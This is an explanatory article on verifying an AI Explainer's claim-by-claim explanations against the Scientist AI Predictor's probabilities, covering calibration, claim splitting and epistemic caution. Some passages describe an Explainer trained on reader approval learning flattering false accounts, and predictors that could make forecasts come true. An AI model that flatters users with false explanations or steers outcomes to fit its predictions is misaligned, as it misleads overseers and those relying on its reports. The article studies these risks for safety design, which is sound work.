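# Checking the claims in an AI's explanation against its own probabilities

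## Why a calibrated answer can come with an unreliable explanation

A predictor of statement probabilities is an AI system that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It does not chat or give advice. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the sample input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the sample output is 0.05. (LawZero is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 to build a system of this kind.)

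An engineer who reads that a pump has a one-in-three chance of failing within a year will find it hard to act on that number without knowing the reasons behind it, so a design of this kind usually has a second component, the Explainer, which gives reasons in words. Because the number and the explanation come from the same machine, the engineer will probably trust them about equally. That would be a mistake, because later outcomes will show how good the machine's numbers are, but there is no comparable check on its explanations.

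One remedy is to use the Predictor to check the explanation too. This claim-level check breaks the explanation into single claims, has the Predictor estimate how likely each one is to be true, and releases the explanation only if every probability is high. Its potential benefit depends on what the usual grading of probabilities leaves out.

### How outcomes grade a probability

The numbers in this example are fictitious. If the Predictor knows only that a factory pump has an ordinary seal, the chance that the pump fails in its first year is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (one failure for every four survivals). A passed pressure test halves the odds, and a clean record for the same model at other sites halves them again. A seal from a recalled batch multiplies them by 8.

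| What the Predictor has to go on | Odds of failure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seal | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Ordinary seal, passed test | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Ordinary seal, passed test, clean record elsewhere | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Recalled seal, passed test, clean record elsewhere | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This pump has the recalled seal, so the Predictor's answer is about 33%. It also gives each of the three facts, taken alone, a probability of about 0.98. These probabilities are below 1 because the Predictor's information about the pump is mostly paperwork, which is sometimes wrong.

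The outcome for one pump can't show whether 33% was a good answer, since the pump will either fail or not. The Predictor is calibrated if, among the statements it gives probability p, a share p turn out true. To test this, an evaluator gathers many pumps that received about 33%, waits a year and counts the failures. If about a third have failed, the Predictor was calibrated at that level. Calibration describes groups of statements, and it is harder to say what it guarantees about any single one.

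Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. If half the pumps in a fleet are like this one, with a 33% chance of failing, and the other half have ordinary seals and a 6% chance, about a fifth of the fleet will fail. A forecaster who gives every pump a 20% chance is therefore roughly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which pumps to repair.

A scoring rule catches the difference. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 33% scores 0.44 if the pump fails and 0.11 if it survives. If the true chance of failure is q, a forecaster who answers p can expect an average score of

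q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so reporting a p above or below q makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. In the mixed fleet, the forecaster who gives every pump 20% averages a score of about 0.158, and one who distinguishes the recalled seals from the ordinary ones averages about 0.139.

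### Why the score never reaches the words

A model that gives a pump a 33% chance of failing might cite the pump's recalled seal, or it might blame worn bearings when the bearings are new. With either explanation, the forecast's score is (0.33 − y)², where y is 1 if the pump fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score depends only on the probability and the outcome, not on the text. More data will not help, because the average score over a thousand pumps would be the same even if every explanation blamed worn bearings.

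Somebody still has to decide which text appears, and the obvious method is to ask readers which one they like. Developers train today's chatbots in roughly this way. They first train the model to imitate human text, then reward it for answers that users approve of. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the resulting pressure can lead to flattery that seems harmless, or to something worse. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio similarly complained that training for positive feedback gives models goals that nobody chose for them.

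The same thing can happen to explanations even if the Predictor has no faults. Suppose developers train the Predictor properly, freeze it, and then have the Explainer write ten accounts of the 33%. They keep whichever account the factory's staff rate highest and train the Explainer to write more like it. The manager who bought the seals will dislike an account that mentions the recall, so one that blames the night shift may get a higher rating. After enough rounds, the Explainer has learned to write what the staff like, while the number is still 33% and its score is still excellent. This is an argument from incentives, not an experimental result, but it assumes only that accounts are selected for approval and that no other step in training checks whether they are true.

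### The Scientist AI design

The Scientist AI is the closest published design to this arrangement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, with one part that generates theories about the world and another that answers questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalized it, and the names Predictor (written Q) and Explainer come from that paper.

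The training target for Q is a Bayesian posterior. Roughly, this means starting with a broad prior over causal models of the world that favours short descriptions, updating it on a fixed dataset, and reading off the probability of any statement in any context. Nobody can do this exactly, so a neural network approximates it. The training objective is zero when the network's answers match the posterior and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the prior, the model class and the data, and not on the effects those answers will have. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong, for instance because there was too little data.

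An evaluator can wait a year and compute the Brier score for the pumps. But under the 2026 design, developers may not use errors measured after deployment to choose among versions of the Predictor, because that would favour versions that make the world fit their forecasts. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Developers may use later outcomes only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run.

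The design is also distinctive in how it handles data. Most of what people write is assertion, and a good deal of it is false, so a system that treated text as fact would absorb the falsehoods. A preprocessing step therefore sorts every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven statements count as factual observations. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said a particular thing at a particular time. One example in the 2026 paper is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The FAQ did state this, but the Predictor treats the claim itself as a separate statement and a latent variable, meaning that nobody observed it directly and the Predictor must infer its probability. Whenever a record has the form "A claimed x", the Explainer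 must include x itself among the possible explanations, so the Predictor has to assign x a probability even in fields where the data consist almost entirely of people's claims.

For the pump, the context might include an inspector's report that the pump passed its pressure test. It is close to certain that the report exists. The probability that the pump passed is 0.98, inferred from the report, the usual reliability of such reports, and any other relevant evidence. The two probabilities are usually close, but they can be very different. If the supplier has written a letter denying that the seal belongs to the recalled batch, "The supplier denies that the seal is from the recalled batch" should get a probability near 1, while "The seal is not from the recalled batch" should get about 0.02. Both are proper statements to put to the Predictor, and an explanation that reported only the supplier's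 denial would score very well. Anyone who applies the claim-level check therefore needs to know whether each claim is that a source said something or that the thing is true.

### Reasons that do some work, and reasons written afterwards

In the 2026 paper the Explainer is a device for getting better answers. Given a query, it proposes a small set of relevant statements, possibly arranged in a chain or a graph, and the Predictor supplies their truth values. The system then averages over the possibilities. To see this with the pump, hold the test result and the clean record fixed and let the Explainer propose "The seal is from the recalled batch". The Predictor gives that 0.98. The chance of failure is 1/3 if the statement is true and 1/17 if it is false, so the answer is

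0.98 × 1/3 + 0.02 × 1/17 ≈ 0.328,

which is the 33% from before. Real queries involve far too many statements to enumerate, so the system samples sets of them and averages the results. Bengio and colleagues compare a good set of statements to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would. The system can return the statements along with the number, as a trace of how it got there.

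A reason of this sort comes before the answer and helps produce it. But the Predictor can also answer in a single pass of the neural network, without the Explainer. No statement about seals is then part of the calculation, at least not in words, so any text next to the number must come from a later step. LawZero's blog describes the Explainer as the component that supplies natural-language explanations for the Predictor's raw outputs, which fits this second case better. One component may be meant to do both jobs. A reader of the finished explanation can't tell which job the component was doing, and the claim-level check doesn't help, because a true sentence about the seal gets 0.98 whether it helped produce the 33% or was added afterwards.

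In the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, explanations are supposed to reduce the uncertainty of the system's quick answers and to be internally coherent, as measured by the joint probability of their statements. But Bengio and colleagues expected that the intuitive answer to a particular question, often the more precise one, would generally remain uninterpretable. They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but still judges a splash by feel. They hope that a user could keep questioning the system and get gradually more detailed explanations.

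In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the Explainer, which they call a generator, quite a lot of freedom. They accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator (their term for the Predictor) evaluates those arguments and that whatever the generator can do is subject to the estimator's approval. This follows the theory of proof systems, where a weak but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. The arrangement depends heavily on what "approval" means. In a proof system, it means that the verifier has checked a proof, but somebody has to decide what it means for an explanation of why a pump may fail.

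### The rule, and how much of it exists on paper

The claim-level check is one such decision. Let an explanation consist of claims c₁, …, cₖ, let x be the context, and choose a threshold t, say 0.95. The explanation passes if

Q(cᵢ | x) ≥ t for every i from 1 to k.

An explanation fails if any one of its claims is weak, however strong the others are. The three facts about the pump pass at 0.98 each, but the story about worn bearings fails, assuming the Predictor has seen the maintenance log and gives it a probability of something like 0.03. This improves on the Brier score, which did not reflect the difference. The rule applies only to the reasons, cᵢ, and not to the conclusion that the pump will fail within the year, which is reported with its own probability of only 0.33.

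The published design already includes much of what this check needs. The Predictor accepts any valid statement of limited length as a query, so it can evaluate the claims in an explanation as readily as the original question. The Explainer's output already consists of separate statements, and the Predictor already assigns probabilities to them. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described using thresholds to classify a statement as true if its probability is close enough to 1, false if it is close enough to 0, and unknown otherwise. He argues that such a system, with enough data and computing power, might withhold things it could have told us, but that its confident verdicts would deserve trust. The 2026 paper defines the same three-way classifier. Requiring a verdict of "true" for every claim in an explanation would provide the claim-level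 check.

Bengio and colleagues do not take that step, though. Their design has a gate on what the system releases, and it is a gate against harm. The system withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of some specified harmful event by at least a set amount, compared with giving no prediction. What goes into that calculation is the effect of releasing the number. So the gate could block a perfectly accurate forecast about making a toxin, and it has no special reason to block a false story about bearings. They do require explicit, audited criteria for any choice among candidate outputs outside the Predictor, and reader approval is not among the acceptable criteria they list, which would discourage the flattery described above. Truth of the accompanying prose isn't on the list either. (They also argue that training penalises rationales that fail to support their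 conclusions, which concerns how statements fit together and not whether each one clears a bar.)

Whoever implements the check still has to choose t and decide how to turn prose into a list of claims. They also have to decide what belongs in the context x, which presumably includes the evidence about the pump and perhaps also the earlier claims in the same explanation. Finally, they have to decide whether to delete the sentence, write a new explanation or withhold the answer altogether when a claim fails the check.

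The check can also conflict with the Explainer's main job. Averaging over a statement is most useful when the statement is uncertain. If the paperwork were worse and the Predictor gave the recalled seal a probability of only 0.6, the average would come to about 22%. An accurate trace would have to mention the seal, because doubt about the seal is most of the explanation. But "The seal is from the recalled batch" at 0.6 fails at any sensible threshold, so a strict check would suppress what the engineer ought to investigate.

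The 2026 paper contains a way around this, though it uses it for a different purpose. Given the dataset, a statement such as "the probability that the seal is from the recalled batch lies between 0.5 and 0.7" is either true or false, because the posterior is a definite mathematical quantity. The Predictor can therefore assign a high probability to that statement while remaining uncertain about which batch the seal is from. An explanation that reads "the seal may well be from the recalled batch, at odds of about 3 to 2" could then pass the check, while the flat assertion could not. This rewards the Explainer for hedging uncertain claims, provided that whoever splits the explanation into claims keeps each hedge with its claim.

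None of this has been tested on a working Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments on a built one, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, describes researchers as still building it. Evidence about the check therefore has to come from ordinary language models, and it covers only parts of the check, not the whole design.

An informal version is easy to try. *Assessing an LLM's confidence in its own explanations* (2024), a blog post, describes extracting the rules from a model's explanation and giving each one to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to reply only "True" or "False". Converting the log-probabilities of those replies to ordinary probabilities gives one number per rule, much as Q(cᵢ | x) would. However, GPT-4o's number is the probability that the model will write "True" next. It was not trained to be the probability that the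 rule is true, as the Scientist AI's developers intend Q to be.

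## Splitting an explanation into claims that can be checked

The claim-level check needs a list of claims, but an explanation written for people is prose. Suppose the Explainer writes this about the factory pump:

"The seal batch was recalled, but the pump passed its test, so engineers are confident it will last."

One probability for the whole sentence would not be much use, because if it were low, nobody could tell which part made it low. It is also unclear which test the sentence refers to and how long "last" means. So a splitter, usually another language model, first has to turn the sentence into separate statements.

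### From a sentence to a list of statements

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which uses a language model to split text into claims in stages. The model first identifies sentences with checkable content and removes opinion and advice. It then looks for ambiguity. Finally, it breaks each sentence into claims and adds any context the sentence left implicit, using square brackets to mark the inferred words. For example, in an answer about celebrities and the Middle East, "John has called for peace" might become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

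For the Scientist AI there is one more step, because the Predictor accepts only statements that assert a definite property of the world. The pump sentence might end up like this (the names, dates and probabilities are fictitious):

| Words in the explanation | Statement for the Predictor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "The seal batch was recalled" | The manufacturer recalled seal batch 41 in January 2026. | 0.99 |
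| (implied) | The seal in pump P-12 came from batch 41. | 0.98 |
| "the pump passed its test" | Pump P-12 passed a pressure test on 3 March 2026. | 0.98 |
| "engineers are confident" | Both maintenance engineers said on 4 March 2026 that P-12 would not fail in its first year. | 0.97 |
| "it will last" | Pump P-12 will not fail in its first year. | 0.67 |

At a threshold of 0.95 the last claim fails, so the explanation fails too. The claim in the second row is easy to miss because no words in the sentence correspond to it, but without it the recall is irrelevant to this pump.

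The result in the last row depends on how the splitter interprets "The pump will last." If it takes this to mean "Pump P-12 will not fail in its first week", the claim would get a probability close to 1, and the original sentence would pass even though most readers will take it to be about years. Replacing "it" with "pump P-12" doesn't help, because resolving references leaves open the time interval, the population and the measure that make a claim checkable, as Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. It may be safer to give the Predictor the vague wording than to guess. Bengio and colleagues want a Predictor that doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement, so that ambiguity shows up as uncertainty. "The pump will last" should then get a middling probability and fail the check. However, they assume that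 a trained Predictor would have this property and haven't demonstrated it.

The table leaves out two words from the sentence, "but" and "so". "But" suggests that the passed test makes up for the recall, though the two together leave the odds of failure four times as high as for an ordinary, untested seal. "So" presents the earlier facts as grounds for the engineers' confidence, and checking this requires a test of how claims bear on each other. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found the same kind of loss when they inspected cases where a fact-checking model had judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after it was split. The errors included missing causal, comparative and contrastive links. A splitter can recover some of what is lost by stating the link as a separate claim. For example, it could express the "but" as "Pump P-12 is no more likely to fail than an untested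 pump with an ordinary seal", and the Predictor would give that claim a low probability.

When a sentence is ambiguous, Claimify discards all of it, including any clear parts, unless a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation. That is reasonable for a fact-checker who would rather say nothing than check the wrong claim. But if the check decides what to release, a discarded sentence produces no claims, so it can't fail. The check therefore has to count sentences discarded for ambiguity as failures and send them back to the Explainer.

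### Attributed claims need two checks

Suppose the splitter had kept "Engineers are confident that the pump will last" as a single claim. The Predictor would give it a probability of about 0.97, because the engineers did say so, and the explanation would pass. Readers would then believe that the pump will last a year, even though the Predictor gives that a probability of only 0.67.

Splitters built for fact-checking can easily leave this gap. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, includes the prompt it used to extract claims. Under this prompt, the model keeps "John Smith said the law would take effect in July 2026" as a single claim. It extracts the date separately only if the summary clearly presents it as a fact independent of what Smith said. This makes sense for checking whether a summary reports its sources correctly.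 But if the claim-level check worked this way, an Explainer could get almost any claim past it by quoting an expert who had said it.

The remedy is to query both the report and its content, which the Scientist AI already distinguishes. "Engineers are confident" also contains a third statement, about what the engineers really think. Bengio and colleagues class beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so the Predictor can only infer them, and an engineer under pressure to restart the line may express more confidence than they feel. The table therefore uses "said" where the explanation had "are confident".

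Deleting every report whose content fails would be too strict. "The supplier denies that the seal is from the recalled batch" is true and worth knowing, even though the seal almost certainly is from that batch. A workable rule is to allow such a report if the explanation also gives the probability of its content, as in "The engineers expect the pump to last the year, but the chance of that is about 67%". If the explanation offers the report as a reason to believe its content and doesn't give that probability, both the report and its content should have to pass.

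It can also be unclear where an attribution ends. One of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples begins "According to CNN", describes solar power as one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and adds that it could dominate the US grid in as little as ten years. The forecast might be CNN's or the writer's own, so Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence. With two checks, the splitter can still send the forecast to the Predictor, leaving only its source unresolved.

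### Value judgements, forecasts and causal claims

Fact-checking tools tend to discard forecasts. Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines, for example, class "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as uncheckable speculation. But a predictor of probabilities can handle a forecast like any other claim, provided it has a date and a clear criterion. An honest forecast about a pump will rarely reach the 0.95 threshold, so the Explainer can put the probability into the claim, as with a doubtful seal batch: "The chance that P-12 gets through its first year is between 60% and 75%".

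Value judgements need more rewriting. Bengio and colleagues give "Red is the best color" as an example of an invalid statement, which becomes valid as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". Similarly, "The pump is unsafe" could become "The safety officer considers the pump unsafe", but the content of that attributed claim is still too indefinite for the second check. "The pump's chance of failing this year is above the 5% that the plant allows" is better because the Predictor can estimate it and a reader who disagrees can dispute the 5%. Moral claims often have no agreed standard like this. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims with a determinate truth value, and say that the system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth.

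A splitter can lose a causal claim by separating the cause from the effect. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but the mountain's height doesn't explain the city's population. The splitter should therefore keep "The defect in the seal caused the leak" as a separate claim, alongside "The seal was defective" and "The pump leaked".

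Causal claims about the future are claims about what an intervention would do. "Replacing the seal would cut the chance of failure from 33% to 6%" does not follow from the 6% failure rate of similar pumps with ordinary seals, because the recalled batch may have gone mainly to plants that work their pumps harder. Bengio and colleagues write interventions in a separate notation, do(·), and suggest training the Predictor on statements in that form. A splitter would have to use that notation for claims about what a repair would achieve.

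### How well automatic splitters work

The standard method goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure the accuracy of biographies written by language models. GPT-3.5 broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and a second model checked them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Chiang and Lee explain that one variant used no reference text and asked a model whether each fact was true or false. The claim-level check is stricter than FActScore because it requires every claim to pass. A biography with 19 supported facts out of 20 scores 95% on FActScore but fails the claim-level check.

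SAFE (2024) added a separate step to restore context. VERISCORE (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, fiction and opinion, whereas earlier methods treated every piece of a text as checkable. It also shows the model up to three sentences before the current sentence and one after, so that the model can resolve pronouns.

Deciding when a claim is small enough is hard. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, and note that a splitter could go on to extract "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. Trivial claims inflate a score based on the share of claims that pass, but they can't help an explanation that has to pass on every claim.

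Metropolitansky and Larson also ran the most detailed comparison of splitters. They had GPT-4o apply four splitting methods to 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, which produced about 73,000 claims. Using samples of these claims, they measured whether each claim followed from its source and how much of the checkable content became claims. To test for missing context, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web separately for evidence on both versions, and counted how often the verdicts differed.

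| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable content captured | Verdict differs once context is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

(The last column is for Google searches. GPT-4o was also the judge, although a manual review of 80 sentences agreed with 97% of its decisions on what the claims had captured.)

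The middle column is the most worrying for the claim-level check, because content that never becomes a claim reaches the reader unchecked, while an invented claim usually causes a false alarm. VeriScore missed over two-fifths of the checkable content, and Claimify missed about an eighth. These figures leave out forecasts and speculation, which the study treats as uncheckable but the Predictor could have evaluated. The figures in the last column are also quite high. Even with the best method, about one claim in nine got a different verdict once the missing context was restored.

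Later work is more encouraging about ordinary mistakes in splitting. *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking system for answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 randomly chosen segments. The review found problems in eleven, most often a slight change of meaning, but no omissions or invented claims. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average. *CREDENCE* (2026) proves that, given a perfect parser, repairing splits by fixed rules never increases the number of compound claims and always terminates, while a language model repairing its own splits can create new compound claims as it fixes old ones. Leftover compound claims matter because the checking model tends to mark them as supported when the evidence covers only part of them, according to the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*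 (2026).

### When splitting helps and when it harms

Even a good split doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested a rule much like the claim-level check, in which a text counts as supported only if every atomic fact in it is supported. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, and it made checking cost two to four times as much.

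Hu and colleagues set out to explain such results. They combined three splitters with three checkers on four datasets, and found that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. On single claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%. It lowered that of the stronger MiniCheck model from 80.0% to 71.1%. Their explanation is a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k. Splitting reduces the complexity from k₀ to k₁, but it also raises the error from searching for evidence and from the splitting itself, from e to E. The gain is

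A(k₁)(1 − E) − A(k₀)(1 − e).

A strong checker gains little from simpler text, so the errors added by splitting outweigh the benefit. To test this, Hu and colleagues built texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split them into fixed numbers of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 unsplit to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. So a long explanation probably needs splitting, but into pieces closer in size to a sentence than to an atomic fact.

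Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, looked at the evidence that accompanies each piece. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 sub-claims, and had annotators mark the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours. With the unsplit rumour and all its evidence, it scored an F1 of 0.564. The other conditions varied the evidence, and whether the model also received a verdict on each sub-claim:

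| Evidence given with each sub-claim | Correct verdicts | Qwen's own verdicts | No verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, repeated each time | 0.587 | 0.434 | 0.581 |
| Only the matching sentences | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.549 |

The best result required human-selected evidence and the right answers to the sub-claims, which no deployed system would have. With the model's own verdicts and repeated evidence, splitting made the results much worse. The claim-level check could have the same problem, because in its simplest form it gives the Predictor the same long context for every claim. Akhter and colleagues didn't test this directly. They scored a final verdict on the whole rumour, so some of the damage may have come from combining the sub-claim verdicts. But Qwen's verdicts on the sub-claims, which the claim-level check would have to rely on, were also poor, with an F1 of about 0.57.

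*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) suggests using the checker's confidence to choose the size of claims, since that confidence correlated strongly with its accuracy across datasets and claim sizes. This method needs no correct answers, but it would be risky here because a splitter trained to produce confident verdicts could learn to produce claims that pass, for instance by taking "last" to mean a week.

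None of this guarantees that splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no criterion in them for when it does.

### True facts about two people with the same name

A paragraph can be false even when each fact in it is supported separately. The model Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but a different Dick Hanley, from American football, died in 1970. The biography describes a man who never existed, yet its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

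Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and asked language models for biographies, supplying five Wikipedia passages each time. They devised a corrected score, D-FActScore, which groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

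| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beats Tulu on the first score and loses on the second. The results show that checking facts one at a time can miss this mistake almost completely. The percentages don't measure how often current systems make it, because these models date from 2023 and Chiang and Lee chose the names for their ambiguity.

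Replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley", the usual way of restoring context, doesn't fix this because two people have that name. Adding more detail can even hide the error. If the splitter looks up where the Explainer found the date of death, it will write "Dick Hanley, of American football, died in 1970", which is true and passes. If it identifies him from the paragraph, as a reader would, it will write "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970", which the Predictor can reject. Similarly, a factory with two plants could easily have a pump labelled P-12 in each, one with the recalled seal and the other that passed the test. The splitter should then use the serial number to attach both facts to the pump that the explanation appears to describe, even if the Explainer took them from two different files.

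## What a high probability for one claim guarantees

After a splitter separates an explanation into claims, the Predictor gives each one a probability. Suppose "The seal in pump P-12 came from batch 41" gets 0.98 and passes at a threshold of 0.95. That score does not establish the claim, although an engineer who learns that the claim passed will probably treat it as established. What the score means also depends partly on what else was in the query.

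### Leaving the explanation out of the query

Q(y | x) is the probability of the statement y supposing that everything in the context x is true. The context should contain the evidence about the pump but not the explanation. Suppose the Explainer writes: "The night shift ran the pump dry in March. This damaged the seal." On the evidence alone, the Predictor gives the first claim 0.04. The second claim can be true only if the first is, so it gets at most 0.04 too. If the context also included the explanation, both claims would get a probability of 1, and any other explanation would pass the check in the same way.

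Adding only the sentences that come before a claim is a subtler version of the same mistake. Given that the pump ran dry, damage to the seal might get 0.96. This shows that the second claim is plausible if the first is true, but not that the damage happened. (Conditional queries of this kind are useful for testing whether claims fit together.)

The checker could instead add the explanation as a communication act: "The Explainer wrote that the night shift ran the pump dry." That statement is true even if the explanation is wrong. But if the Explainer is usually right, the Predictor will reasonably raise the probability of whatever it writes. The check would then rely partly on the track record of the Explainer, which it is supposed to be checking.

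Bengio and colleagues also require the Predictor to be stateless, which means that its answer depends only on the current query. A checker can therefore ask about the claims in any order and get the same answers. A chatbot's answers also depend on earlier messages in the conversation, so running the check on a chatbot requires a new conversation for each claim.

The Explainer could still influence how its claims are checked if Q averages over statements that the Explainer proposed. With exact probabilities, the choice of statements wouldn't matter because averaging over any of them would give the same total. But Q is only approximate, so a bad choice could change the answer. It seems safer to check claims with a single pass of the network, or with statements from a separately trained Explainer, even if the check is somewhat less accurate.

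### What calibration promises

If the Predictor is calibrated, 98% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.98 are true. The share of passing claims that are true equals their average probability, which is at least the threshold t. Someone who runs thousands of checks can use this to estimate how many passing claims are false, but the engineer can't tell from it whether the claim about P-12 is one of them.

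A probability of 0.98 doesn't even guarantee that claims like the one about P-12 are 98% reliable. Suppose the Predictor gives 0.98 to a claim about the seal batch of each of 1,000 pumps. The factory has electronic records for 900 of the pumps, and 891 of those claims are true. It has handwritten records for the other 100, and only 89 of those claims are true. In total 980 claims are true, so the Predictor is perfectly calibrated at 0.98. But if P-12 has handwritten records, the relevant error rate is 11%, more than twice what the threshold seems to allow.

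Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make this point more generally in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Calibration is a property of a predictor together with a distribution of questions, and a predictor calibrated on the whole distribution can be badly wrong on any part of it. The extreme case is the part containing only the questions the predictor got wrong. A predictor that matched a good Bayesian posterior would do better than calibration requires, because it would use the handwriting as evidence and give those pumps a lower probability. So the engineer also needs some assurance that Q is close to the posterior.

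### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues define a property of this kind, which they call epistemic caution. Write P(y | x) for the exact posterior, the target that Q approximates, and choose a small number ρ. A query is a failure if Q is confident and the posterior isn't:

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or
Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P(y | x) > ρ.

Let F(ρ) be the set of all such queries, and let λ be the distribution of queries the system receives once it is in use. The Predictor is epistemically cautious at level ρ if λ(F(ρ)), the share of queries that are failures, goes to zero as training compute grows. For a Predictor with a fixed amount of training, one can instead require this share to be at most some small ε.

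With ρ = 0.1, a failure on the high side is a claim with probability above 0.95 under Q but below 0.90 under the posterior. So if a claim scores above a threshold of 0.95 in the claim-level check and is not a failure, its posterior probability is at least 0.90. In general, a threshold of t guarantees a posterior probability of at least 2t − 1 for such claims.

The proof that the Scientist AI would have this property depends almost entirely on one assumption. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the share of queries on which Q and the posterior differ by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. On every failure, the two differ by more than ρ/2, so the share of failures also goes to zero. Nobody has tested the assumption on a trained Predictor.

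They also caution that the guarantee is distributional, so after any finite amount of training Q may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that turns out to be wrong when experiments reach untested conditions. The rare failures can also be concentrated on one topic. If one query in a thousand concerns pumps from a particular supplier, Q could be overconfident about every one of those pumps and still meet a limit of ε = 0.001.

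The distribution λ also matters because an evaluator might measure ε on ordinary questions, while the check applies Q to claims that an Explainer has chosen, perhaps because the Predictor overrates them. In addition, Q is compared with the posterior rather than with the facts about the pump. If the factory's paperwork is forged, both Q and the posterior can give a false claim 0.98, and this doesn't count as a failure.

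### Getting a probability from a language model

There are three common ways to get a claim's probability from a present-day language model. The simplest is to ask for a number. Another, similar to the informal test with GPT-4o, has the model judge the claim true or false and takes the score from its next-word probabilities:

P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")).

This method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), that paper found that large enough models could predict, to some extent, when they were right. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The last method is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how often the claim comes up. This measure is rather coarse, because with fewer than 19 samples, only 100%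 agreement reaches a threshold of 0.95.

These methods can give very different results. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared them for two recent models on 99 trivia questions, using three extra samples to measure agreement. Their version of the "True" method had the model report a probability as text. Matta and colleagues compared them for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 factual questions from SimpleQA, with 16 samples each. The figures below are the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

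| Model and source | Stated number | Probability of "True" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Meyer and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek Flash (Meyer and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 30B (Matta and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

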